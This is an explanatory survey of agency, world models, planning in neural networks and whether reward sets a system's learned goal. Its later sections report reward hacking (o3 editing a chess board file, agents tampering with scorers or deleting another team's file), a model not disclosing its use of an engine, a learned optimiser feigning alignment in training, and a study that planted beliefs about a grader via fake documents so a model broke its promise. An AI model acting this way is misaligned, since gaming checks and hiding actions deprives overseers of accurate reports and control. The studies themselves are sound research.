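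Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains from trade that traders achieved. Suppose two buyers value an item at 100 and 70, and two sellers can each supply one, at costs of 40 and 80. The largest possible total gain is 60, when the buyer at 100 trades with the seller at 40 and the other two don't trade. If the buyer at 100 trades with the seller at 80, and the buyer at 70 with the seller at 40, the gains are 20 + 30 = 50, and efficiency is 83 percent.

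Across five markets, the random programs that could not trade at a loss averaged nearly 99 percent efficiency, compared with about 98 percent for the students and 78 percent for the unrestricted programs. The rule against losses raised efficiency by blocking harmful trades and giving buyers who valued the item highly a better chance of outbidding the rest. High efficiency alone is therefore not enough to show that the traders are skilled or that the market has a goal. Because efficiency measures total gains, the experiment also doesn't show that a trader who bids at random does as well for itself as one who thinks.

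### When a board plans for a company

Even when somebody plans, it may not be clear that the firm does. Suppose a company exists to make money for its shareholders. Its board decides to replace the chief executive and pays a recruitment agency to find candidates. The board compares them and picks one, and the company, as a legal person, signs the contract. The goal is the company's, but the agency has much of the knowledge and the board does the planning. The directors also have their own goals, such as keeping their seats.

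The whole arrangement meets the working definition with respect to the company's goal, though no single part does. It is harder to decide how much to count as part of the agent. The Indian textile firms got some of their planning from consultants who left after five months, so counting the consultants would mean that each firm became a different agent when they left. A better test is whether a firm keeps an ability after the people who supplied it leave. Bloom and three colleagues revisited the firms eight or nine years after the experiment and reported in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Firms often blamed this on managers leaving and directors not having enough time. The dropped practices had depended on particular people, while the rest had become part of how the firms worked.

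In the retail chains, headquarters sets the prices, but the facts that would justify local prices are in each store's sales records. A chain can therefore hold information without using it in its plans. A person can also fail to use what she knows, but in a company the reason may be that one department has the information, another makes the plans, and the two rarely talk.

### Penalty takers

Games seem to offer the clearest cases of planning, because the rules define the goal and the options. In football, a penalty taker and a goalkeeper choose sides at almost the same moment. In *Professionals Play Minimax*, Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) studied 1,417 penalties from professional matches. A kicker's natural side is the one he can hit more easily with his stronger foot. The table shows how often the kicker scored.

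| | Goalkeeper dives to the natural side | Goalkeeper dives to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to the natural side** | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| **Kick to the other side** | 95.0% | 58.3% |

In equilibrium, the kicker mixes the two sides so that the goalkeeper does equally well whichever way he dives. If p is the share of kicks to the other side, this requires 95.0p + 69.9(1 − p) = 58.3p + 92.9(1 − p), which makes p about 38.5 percent. The professionals kicked to that side 40.0 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, goalkeepers should dive to the other side 42.0 percent of the time, and they did so 42.3 percent of the time. Palacios-Huerta also found no detectable pattern linking players' choices to their earlier ones, whereas people who try to act randomly usually switch too often.

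Hardly any footballer works out this equation. Kickers and goalkeepers could get close to these percentages through practice, by each going more often to whichever side has been working. People can also plan, and a penalty taker may have studied the goalkeeper's past dives. The percentages are evidence that the players respond well to each other, but they don't show whether the players do it through practice or planning.

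### Chess with and without search

Chess programs plan, as we can confirm by inspecting how they choose moves. Suppose a program considers two moves. After move A, the opponent has two replies, which would leave the program with a 90 or a 20 percent chance of winning. After move B, the chances are 60 or 50 percent. The opponent will presumably pick the reply that is worse for the program, so the program rates A at 20 percent and B at 50 percent, and plays B. Strong programs such as Stockfish look many moves ahead in this way and skip unpromising lines.

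In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to play chess without searching ahead. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion estimates, at 50 milliseconds each. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the highest-scoring one. It can't have relied on memory, because new games soon reach positions that are not in the data.

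The network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs, with its own ratings. Two of the programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, have networks that can play with or without search.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
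| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | – | 2711 |

A program can play extremely well without searching, but search still helps a great deal. It raised Leela's rating by 440 points, and a player with a lead that large can expect to score about 93 percent of the points in a match.

The network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. Many moves then had a predicted chance of winning of nearly 100 percent, so it switched between different ways of winning and sometimes completed none of them. In one game, a smaller version with 9 million parameters chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. Because it had no record of its earlier moves, it might not have followed through on the longer one. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish, a program that searches, choose among the best moves once the network was winning easily.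 The version that played on Lichess therefore had some help from search.

Whether this network plans depends on how strictly we define planning. It compares about 30 moves by their predicted chances of winning, but like the delivery robot that looks up stored values, it doesn't explicitly work out what would follow from each move. Stockfish looked ahead when it produced the training data, much as the engineer planned for the robot with a fixed instruction. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a similar chess network, so this one may still do some planning as it calculates a score.

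A single good move is weak evidence for or against planning. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example of what it calls long-term planning, in which another network finds a famous king march by the English grandmaster Nigel Short. The march takes several moves and looks like a plan, but a network could also find it by evaluating each position separately and correctly choosing to move the king again.

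### Which accounts count them as agents

| System | World model | Planning | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peregrine in the last seconds of an attack | The rule that fits its path needs none | None found | Natural selection and hunger |
| Dragonfly | Of its own body and its prey | None found | Natural selection and hunger |
| Rat early in training | Of what the lever produces | Possible | Hunger |
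| Rat with a habit | Not in use | None | Hunger and past rewards |
| Textile firm or retail chain | Incomplete | By owners and managers | Owners |
| Penalty taker | Likely | Possible | Rules of the game, and the wish to win |
| Stockfish | Rules of chess | Yes | Programmers |
| Chess network without search | Disputed | Not explicit | A loss function for matching Stockfish's estimates |

Only Stockfish clearly meets every part of the working definition, except the clause about goals, since its programmers built in the aim of winning. The falcon lacks planning, which the definition treats as essential, even though a hunting predator is one of its standard examples. A defender of the planning requirement could reply that a falcon plans before the attack, when it chooses its prey and height. That may be true, but these experiments didn't test it. It seems more reasonable to drop the requirement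 for agency in general and keep it for arguments that depend on planning, such as Carlsmith's about power-seeking.

On the economic account, the falcon and the dragonfly are agents as long as their choices consistently favour catching prey. They are also agents on the biological account, because they starve if they fail. On the interpretive account, it depends on what the observer wants to predict. The steering rule predicts the curve of the final approach better than "it wants the duck" does, but the desire is more useful for predicting what the falcon does after a miss, because it explains why the bird swoops again. The causal account would require an experiment that changed the effect of the falcon's turns, for instance with lenses that shifted its view, to see whether it relearned how to steer. On the present evidence, the dragonfly has a stronger claim to agency than the falcon under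 Miehling and colleagues' stricter version, which requires an inner representation of how actions relate to outcomes.

A rat that presses a lever out of habit fails the causal test at first, but it will learn to stop if the lever starts to deliver disgusting pellets. Whether it passes therefore depends on how much time the experimenter allows. The textile firms changed their practices once somebody had shown them what the practices did, so they pass with five months of help. A retail chain passes for changes that affect all its customers but does much worse for a change in one town. It also fails the economic test of consistency if the outcome is profit in each store, unless the owners care about the brand.

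The market of random traders is an agent only in the loosest sense. An economist could describe it as maximising the gains from trade and be nearly right about the total gains. But the traders pursue no goal, and if someone removes the rule against trading at a loss, nothing in the market acts to restore its efficiency. The causal account therefore excludes the market. The AI account does too, because nothing in the market chooses actions in order to score well.

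Penalty takers count as agents on every account, mostly because of what people can do when they aren't taking penalties. Stockfish and the network both count as agents for Russell and Norvig, and an opponent can predict either one by assuming that it wants to win. They differ on the causal account. If the rules changed so that the checkmated player wins, a programmer could reverse the scores that Stockfish gives to finished games. Stockfish would then steer toward its own checkmate whenever its search found one, though its estimates for other positions would still reflect the old goal. The network would keep playing for an ordinary win until someone retrained it.

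## Does success at many goals require a world model?

A falcon can catch a duck with a steering rule that contains no model of the duck. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a much broader claim in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Brooks held that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour could come from systems that keep sensing and acting without any internal representation of their surroundings. Developers have since trained model-free systems that handle many different tasks, which seemed to support his view.

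But the falcon's rule serves only one goal. Richens and colleagues studied systems that can reach a wide range of goals, including some that take many steps. They proved that such a system's policy must contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, where the chances of moving from one state to another never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state. It receives a goal, which is either a sequence of steps to complete in order or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence.

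The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 80 percent of the highest chance that any agent could have.

Anyone who can see what such an agent would do for each goal can work out P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

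√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.2. At depth 51 the error is at most √[0.5 / (50 × 0.8)], or about 0.11. At depth 201 it is at most √[0.5 / (200 × 0.8)], or about 0.06. Even an agent that fails often must have an accurate model if its failure rate stays the same on deep enough goals. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 401.

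Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 51 with a failure rate of 0.2 is about 0.022, more than twice P. The theorem therefore doesn't require the agent to know about an event that happens once in a hundred tries, even a disastrous one.

### How either-or goals reveal the model

The delivery robot illustrates how the proof works. Each time it drives from the depot to the corner, it has a 0.3 chance of finding the street blocked, whatever happened on earlier trips. Someone who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It succeeds if it sounds its horn and then finds the street blocked at most k times in its next ten trips, or if it flashes its lights and then finds the street blocked more than k times. The robot can't influence the roadworks, so its first action is in effect a bet on how often they will block the street.

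| k | Chance of at most k blockages | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Lights |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Lights |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Horn |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Horn |

A perfect robot switches from lights to horn at k = 3, and 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may accept a bet with only half the better bet's chance of success. It could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could range from 0.2 to 0.4. More trips narrow the range. Each trip adds two steps to the first action, so ten trips make a goal of depth 21, and the depths of 51 and 201 above correspond to 25 and 100 trips. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces the whole transition model.

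Richens and colleagues proved that when an agent must reach each goal with its next action, even a perfect policy puts no limits on what the transition probabilities could be. To pick the most reliable road to the corner, the robot has to know which road is most reliable, but not how reliable it is. If all the actions had the same effects, any choice would be perfect, whatever those effects were. The result therefore doesn't refute Brooks's claim for systems whose goals are all one step away.

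Others had argued earlier that successful systems need models. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that the regulator doesn't act at random, and that a regulator that takes the same action in every state would satisfy it. Savage's theorem shows how to infer an agent's beliefs from its consistent choices, but those beliefs may be false. The new theorem shows how to recover the environment's actual probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds.

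### What the experiments found

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave their agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. For the agents with the most experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200. For those with the least, the error stayed above 0.15 at every depth, presumably because their own model of the environment was about that inaccurate.

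The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. But these agents already had a model, which they had learned from experience and used to plan. The experiments confirm that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. They don't test whether a model-free system acquires one, so that claim depends on the proof.

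### Random choices, hidden states and causes

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent can act at random, its failure rate has to be below one half for the theorem to hold. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between horn and lights always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices contain no information about the roadworks.

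The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent has unlimited time, so it can complete the required steps by wandering at random and needs knowledge only for its first choice. That choice still depends on the true probabilities, because the goals refer to true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could succeed without knowing the underlying world. For example, a robot whose goal is to see "delivered" on its screen has to know what makes the message appear, which may have nothing to do with the parcel. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

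Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. Suppose a perfect robot would rather bet on one blocked trip than on four clear trips in a row, but would bet on the clear trips if there were only three. Then the chance of a blockage, p, must be at least (1 − p)⁴ and at most (1 − p)³, which puts it between 0.276 and 0.318.

Coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that a system that keeps choosing well after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned what causes what. For example, a program that forecasts storms from a barometer normally only has to know that low readings and storms go together. But if someone sets the needle by hand, the program should ignore the reading, and for that it has to know that the weather moves the needle, not the other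 way round.

Their proof works by finding the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches, then deducing the causes from them. It holds for almost all environments, but only for decisions that don't affect the environment, such as forecasts. So it doesn't cover the delivery robot, or the causal test of agency, in which an experimenter changes what a system's actions do.

### Containing a model and planning with it

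Suppose the robot in the horn-and-lights example looks up its first action for each k in a table that an engineer filled in. It will switch at k = 3, and an observer can recover the 0.3 from its choices, even though the robot has predicted nothing. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

How the theorem bears on the working definition therefore depends on what counts as having a world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the term is still ambiguous and that people can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model. If an implicit model is enough, every agent that can reach a wide range of distant goals has a world model, but if a system has to consult its model when it acts, the theorem doesn't settle whether these agents have one.

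The best argument for the stronger conclusion is that such a table would be far too big. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical system could store an answer for each. A system that handles all of them has to work out its answers from something more compact, and it is hard to see what that could be other than a model the system uses. But the proof needs only a small selection of goals, which a table could cover. Even a system that uses a model might not plan with it by comparing several courses of action, and researchers have to examine the system's internals to find out whether it does.

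### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network with its search switched off. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network picks the sacrifice by looking ahead to the checkmate, information about h4 should affect its choice of first move.

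The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the numbers for one square from the second run into the first. When they did this for the square where White's second move would land, the right first move became less likely, with an average effect equivalent to a drop from 50 to 13 percent. For the most influential square with no special role in the puzzle, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50 to about 37 percent.

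They also trained a probe, a small program that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal activity. It identified White's second move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues picked positions where look-ahead was especially likely, followed only one line of play in each, and didn't test whether the network compares several lines. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

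The same network can compute the right move and then play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped at each of its 15 layers. The paper collects 8,648 difficult puzzles in which stopping at an earlier layer would have produced the solution, but the full calculation didn't. These puzzles also showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead.

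Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned bias toward safe play was overriding the look-ahead. They adjusted the network's activity so that reducing the opponent's threats counted for less, and the network then solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. They also cite similar cases in language models, where a correct answer can be read partway through the calculation but is gone by the end, for example because the model tends to agree with the user. So even when researchers have located a planning process inside a network, they can't reliably predict from it what the network will do.

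### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learned the game by a model-free method. To count as planning, the network had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence.

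Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Across the board, the predicted pushes usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In one puzzle, the network began with an obvious but impossible route, then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers could also steer the network into carrying out a plan by inserting that plan into its internal representation.

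Extra computing time also improves the plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that the solve rate of such a network rises by 4.7 percent when it processes its first view of the board ten times. Sometimes the network goes in a circle before making a push it can't undo. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), its plans change 60 percent faster during these detours than at other times, so the detours seem to give it time to plan.

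This is better evidence of planning than the chess results, because the network switches to another course of action after predicting where the first would lead. It also shows that "model-free" describes how developers built and trained a system, and that the trained system may still predict and plan.

### A language model in a maze

Language models are harder to examine, partly because they can plan in the text they write as well as in their internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites several studies in which models settled on later words before writing the ones in between. It also tested for plans in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, as the model acted as an agent and tried to cross grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing before choosing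 each move.

The model chose an optimal move every time in grids without inner walls, but only 67 percent of the time in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to superficial features of the layout.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
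| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short paths, key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| Same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

When the grid had no door, the key was useless, and about 97 percent of the model's moves were optimal. Of the non-optimal moves, 75 percent took it toward the key, or about 2 percent of all its moves. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions.

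The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the best probe labelled about 75 percent of the squares correctly. It was poor at finding walls but placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, accuracy dropped to 60 percent.

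On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Even among moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 58 percent were optimal on that map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but the share of mistakes that fitted the map was highest in grids with few walls, where two of the four possible moves are often optimal, so some would have fitted it by chance.

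Another program tried to read the model's next ten moves together. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent afterwards. That increase is unsurprising if the model had by then written down which move it would make. Longer plans were easier to read before the reasoning, when the program got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing each move at random. But a program could beat random guessing just by learning which sequences are common, since a path across a grid often continues in the same direction.

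It is also unclear whether the model uses what the probes found. The researchers moved the model or its goal to a different place on the grid, ran the model, and copied the resulting activity into its run on the original grid. Its choice of moves changed only when they copied the activity in every layer at once. Changing single layers at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. By contrast, researchers changed the moves of the chess and Sokoban networks by altering particular representations.

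## Does the reward or loss function set the system's goal?

The language model in the maze sometimes went after useless keys, although nobody had told it to collect them. The working definition assumes that a reward or loss function sets an agent's goals. This assumption works for a chess engine such as Stockfish, whose programmers wrote the value of a win into its search. It works less well for a neural network, because developers use the training objective to adjust the network's parameters and usually leave it out of the finished system. The network's learned goal, the outcome it pursues after training, may therefore differ from that objective. This could happen even if a reward can express every goal, as the reward hypothesis holds.

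### One update in numbers

Suppose developers train a delivery robot to choose between two houses, the customer's and a neighbour's. It gets a reward of 1 for choosing the customer's house and 0 for choosing the neighbour's. People who expect a parcel often leave the porch light on, and in every training run only the customer's light is on.

The robot receives two signals about each house. The address signal is 1 if the house number matches the label and 0 otherwise. The light signal is 2 if the porch is lit and 0 otherwise, because lights stand out in the camera image. The robot multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results to get a score for the house. If the customer's house scores d points more than the neighbour's, the robot picks the customer's house with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−d). Both weights start at 0, so p starts at 0.5.

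Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models by reward, make rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest version, a correct choice changes each weight like this:

new weight = old weight + α × reward × (1 − p) × signal

With a step size α of 0.5, the first correct choice raises the address weight to 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and the light weight to 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. On the next trip, d is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25, so p rises to 0.78. A wrong choice earns a reward of 0, so the weights don't change.

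The weight on the light always grows twice as fast as the weight on the address. When the weights on the address and the light are 1 and 2, d is 5 and the robot picks the right house 99.3 percent of the time. If a customer forgets to turn on the light while the neighbour's is on, the customer's house scores 1 and the neighbour's scores 4, so the robot picks the right house only about 5 percent of the time.

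The reward function was correct and never gave a point for a lit porch. But training would have changed the weights in the same way if the developers had rewarded lit porches from the start. The finished robot contains two weights and no record of what earned the points.

Ngo has argued that people who talk of "giving an AI a goal" overlook the step between the reward and the goal the system learns. If developers reward a system whenever it solves a maths problem, and it can only think during training, it might learn either to solve problems by any available means or to solve them only by thinking. Both goals fit its rewards equally well, but only the first would give it a reason to take over more computers.

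### Whether reward becomes the aim

The view that a system's objective is its goal is easiest to defend when the system calculates with the reward function. The delivery robot that plans its route compares expected rewards, and so does AIXI. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The robot that learned by Q-learning is an intermediate case, since the numbers it looks up are estimates of future reward. For any well-trained system, the objective also provides a sensible first guess about behaviour in familiar conditions, because training tends to remove behaviour that scores badly.

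Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it still has no reason to press the button itself, because training has never strengthened a decision it made to get the button pressed.

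One reply is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. A robot that cares about binned rubbish scores the same as one that cares about reward, as long as the button-presser never makes a mistake. This seems right, but equal scores also give no reason to rule out the robot that cares about reward.

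There are also proofs that some learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume, among other things, that the learner explores widely enough. Turner points out that if such a guarantee applied to people, their own learning would force them to become drug addicts. Real learners avoid some options, so they never find out how rewarding those options are.

Turner limited his argument to policy-gradient training and wrote that he had not analysed what happens when developers start from a language model. This is a large gap because a language model, unlike his robot, has already learned about rewards and graders from text when reinforcement learning begins. If the model sometimes chooses an answer because a grader would like it, and the answer scores well, training can strengthen that way of choosing.

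*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, which is used to judge results during learning, from a target state, which a system steers toward when it acts. This distinction helps explain why people misunderstand each other on this question. Once developers stop adjusting the parameters, only the target state affects what the system does. The porch-light robot's success metric was correct delivery, but it steered mostly toward lit porches.

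### Learned optimisers

A system can also learn to search for good outcomes by itself. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reserve the word "optimiser" for something that searches through possible outputs or plans and scores them by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does not search, and neither do most image classifiers.

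Training is a search through possible parameters, so Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. If training produces a network that runs its own search, they call the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and its criterion the mesa-objective. Training selects the mesa-objective because it led to good scores, and nobody specifies it directly. In a maze where every door is red, for example, the objectives "reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same reward, but they would earn different rewards if the doors were blue.

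This position is compatible with Kenton and colleagues' view that the training process is an agent, because the training process can have one goal and the network another. The Sokoban network that forms and revises routes is plausibly a learned optimiser, although finding plans inside a network does not show that it has an explicit objective.

A wrong goal can do more harm in a system that searches for ways to achieve it. The porch-light robot follows two weights and will at worst deliver to the wrong house. A robot that planned its actions in order to reach lit porches might turn on the porch lights itself. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a planner that understands the base objective and pursues it during training only to protect a different goal, so its training scores would look perfect.

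### Several motives with the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that the same argument supports three different predictions about an AI system: that it will seek reward, that it will follow a patchwork of learned habits, and that it will pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A system with any of these motives can behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. The objective rules out motives that lead to poor scores in training, but several others remain.

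This is the most defensible general position, because it explains the porch-light robot without assuming that every trained system works like it. It doesn't imply that all the candidates are equally likely, since a network may learn simple signals sooner and the ideas it starts with also matter. *Physics of RL* adds that reward-seeking always does well under reinforcement learning, so it is a candidate whatever the task. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change when the system reflects on them.

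### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and everything else 0. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the trained program still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

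They call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a program that stops playing well. The program often hits the coin by accident because the coin lies on its route. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained program got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, against 55.50 percent for a baseline. The difference may only mean that the trained program was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who counted coins and ignored the routes might wrongly conclude that the program's goal was the coin about half the time.

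Langosco and colleagues found other kinds of substitute goal in mazes:

- **A place.** A simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, it went to the corner.
- **A colour.** A program learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time.
- **A means.** A program earned points for opening chests, which required keys, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful instead, it often collected them all before opening the remaining chests.

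The yellow line example shows that whether a goal is "wrong" depends on what the designer intended. The reward never distinguished the line's colour from its shape, so pursuing either one was equally consistent with the program's training.

More varied training can remove some of these ambiguities. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that varying its position within the last fifth of each level was enough for a program to find coins anywhere. But the mouse kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. Variety helps only when developers know which features to vary.

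These experiments clearly show that the reward was not the learned goal, but it is less clear what the system did learn. "Run right" could be a goal or just a habit of pressing a button. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, but they made that calculation only in a small grid world. Their further tests in CoinRun favoured "move right" over "move to the wall". They also found that the part of the program that chose actions and the part that predicted rewards had learned different substitutes, so the program may not have had a single goal.

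### Exploiting the scoring

Unlike the CoinRun program, which missed points it could have had, many language-model agents get the points without doing the job. In 2025 Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, which they could not beat fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Philip Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88 percent of its runs, and that the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36 percent. In one case o3 edited the file that stored the board.

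Behavior that looks like a drive to win by any means can have other explanations. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that it was taking a test of "your ability to play chess". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as working things out by one's own reasoning. In five more games, the model used no engine and lost. Five games are few, and the definition may have made the model more suspicious that it was being tested. Still, a loose reading of the original instructions would explain the change, and a fixed aim of winning would not. Under either explanation, the model was wrong not to disclose the engine.

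Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) compares models more systematically, reporting the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal (2026) reports the highest figure, 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Since developers now train most such agents partly by reward, this spread is good evidence that training by reward does not lead to one fixed level of cheating.

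The rates are much weaker evidence about learned goals. A model might cheat rarely because it cares about the task, because it suspects that someone is checking, or because its developers trained it against these particular tricks. "Cheating" also covers different behaviors. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The deletion could reflect indifference or carelessness.

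The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) quotes a stronger conclusion, that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That would follow if cheating came from a stable disposition, but Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that the same models' cheating rates depend heavily on what they have just seen. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, 94 percent of those that saw a teammate cheat successfully went on to cheat, including agents that rarely did so alone. On a new problem, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate on isolated tasks is therefore weak evidence that a team of agents will not cheat.

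### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model's goal is its grader's approval, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this idea to test copies of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

1. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and other documents about a world in which the automatic grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty.
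2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, so the model had no example of an AI's behaviour to imitate.
3. They gave both copies a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without the tool.

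The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Point in training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

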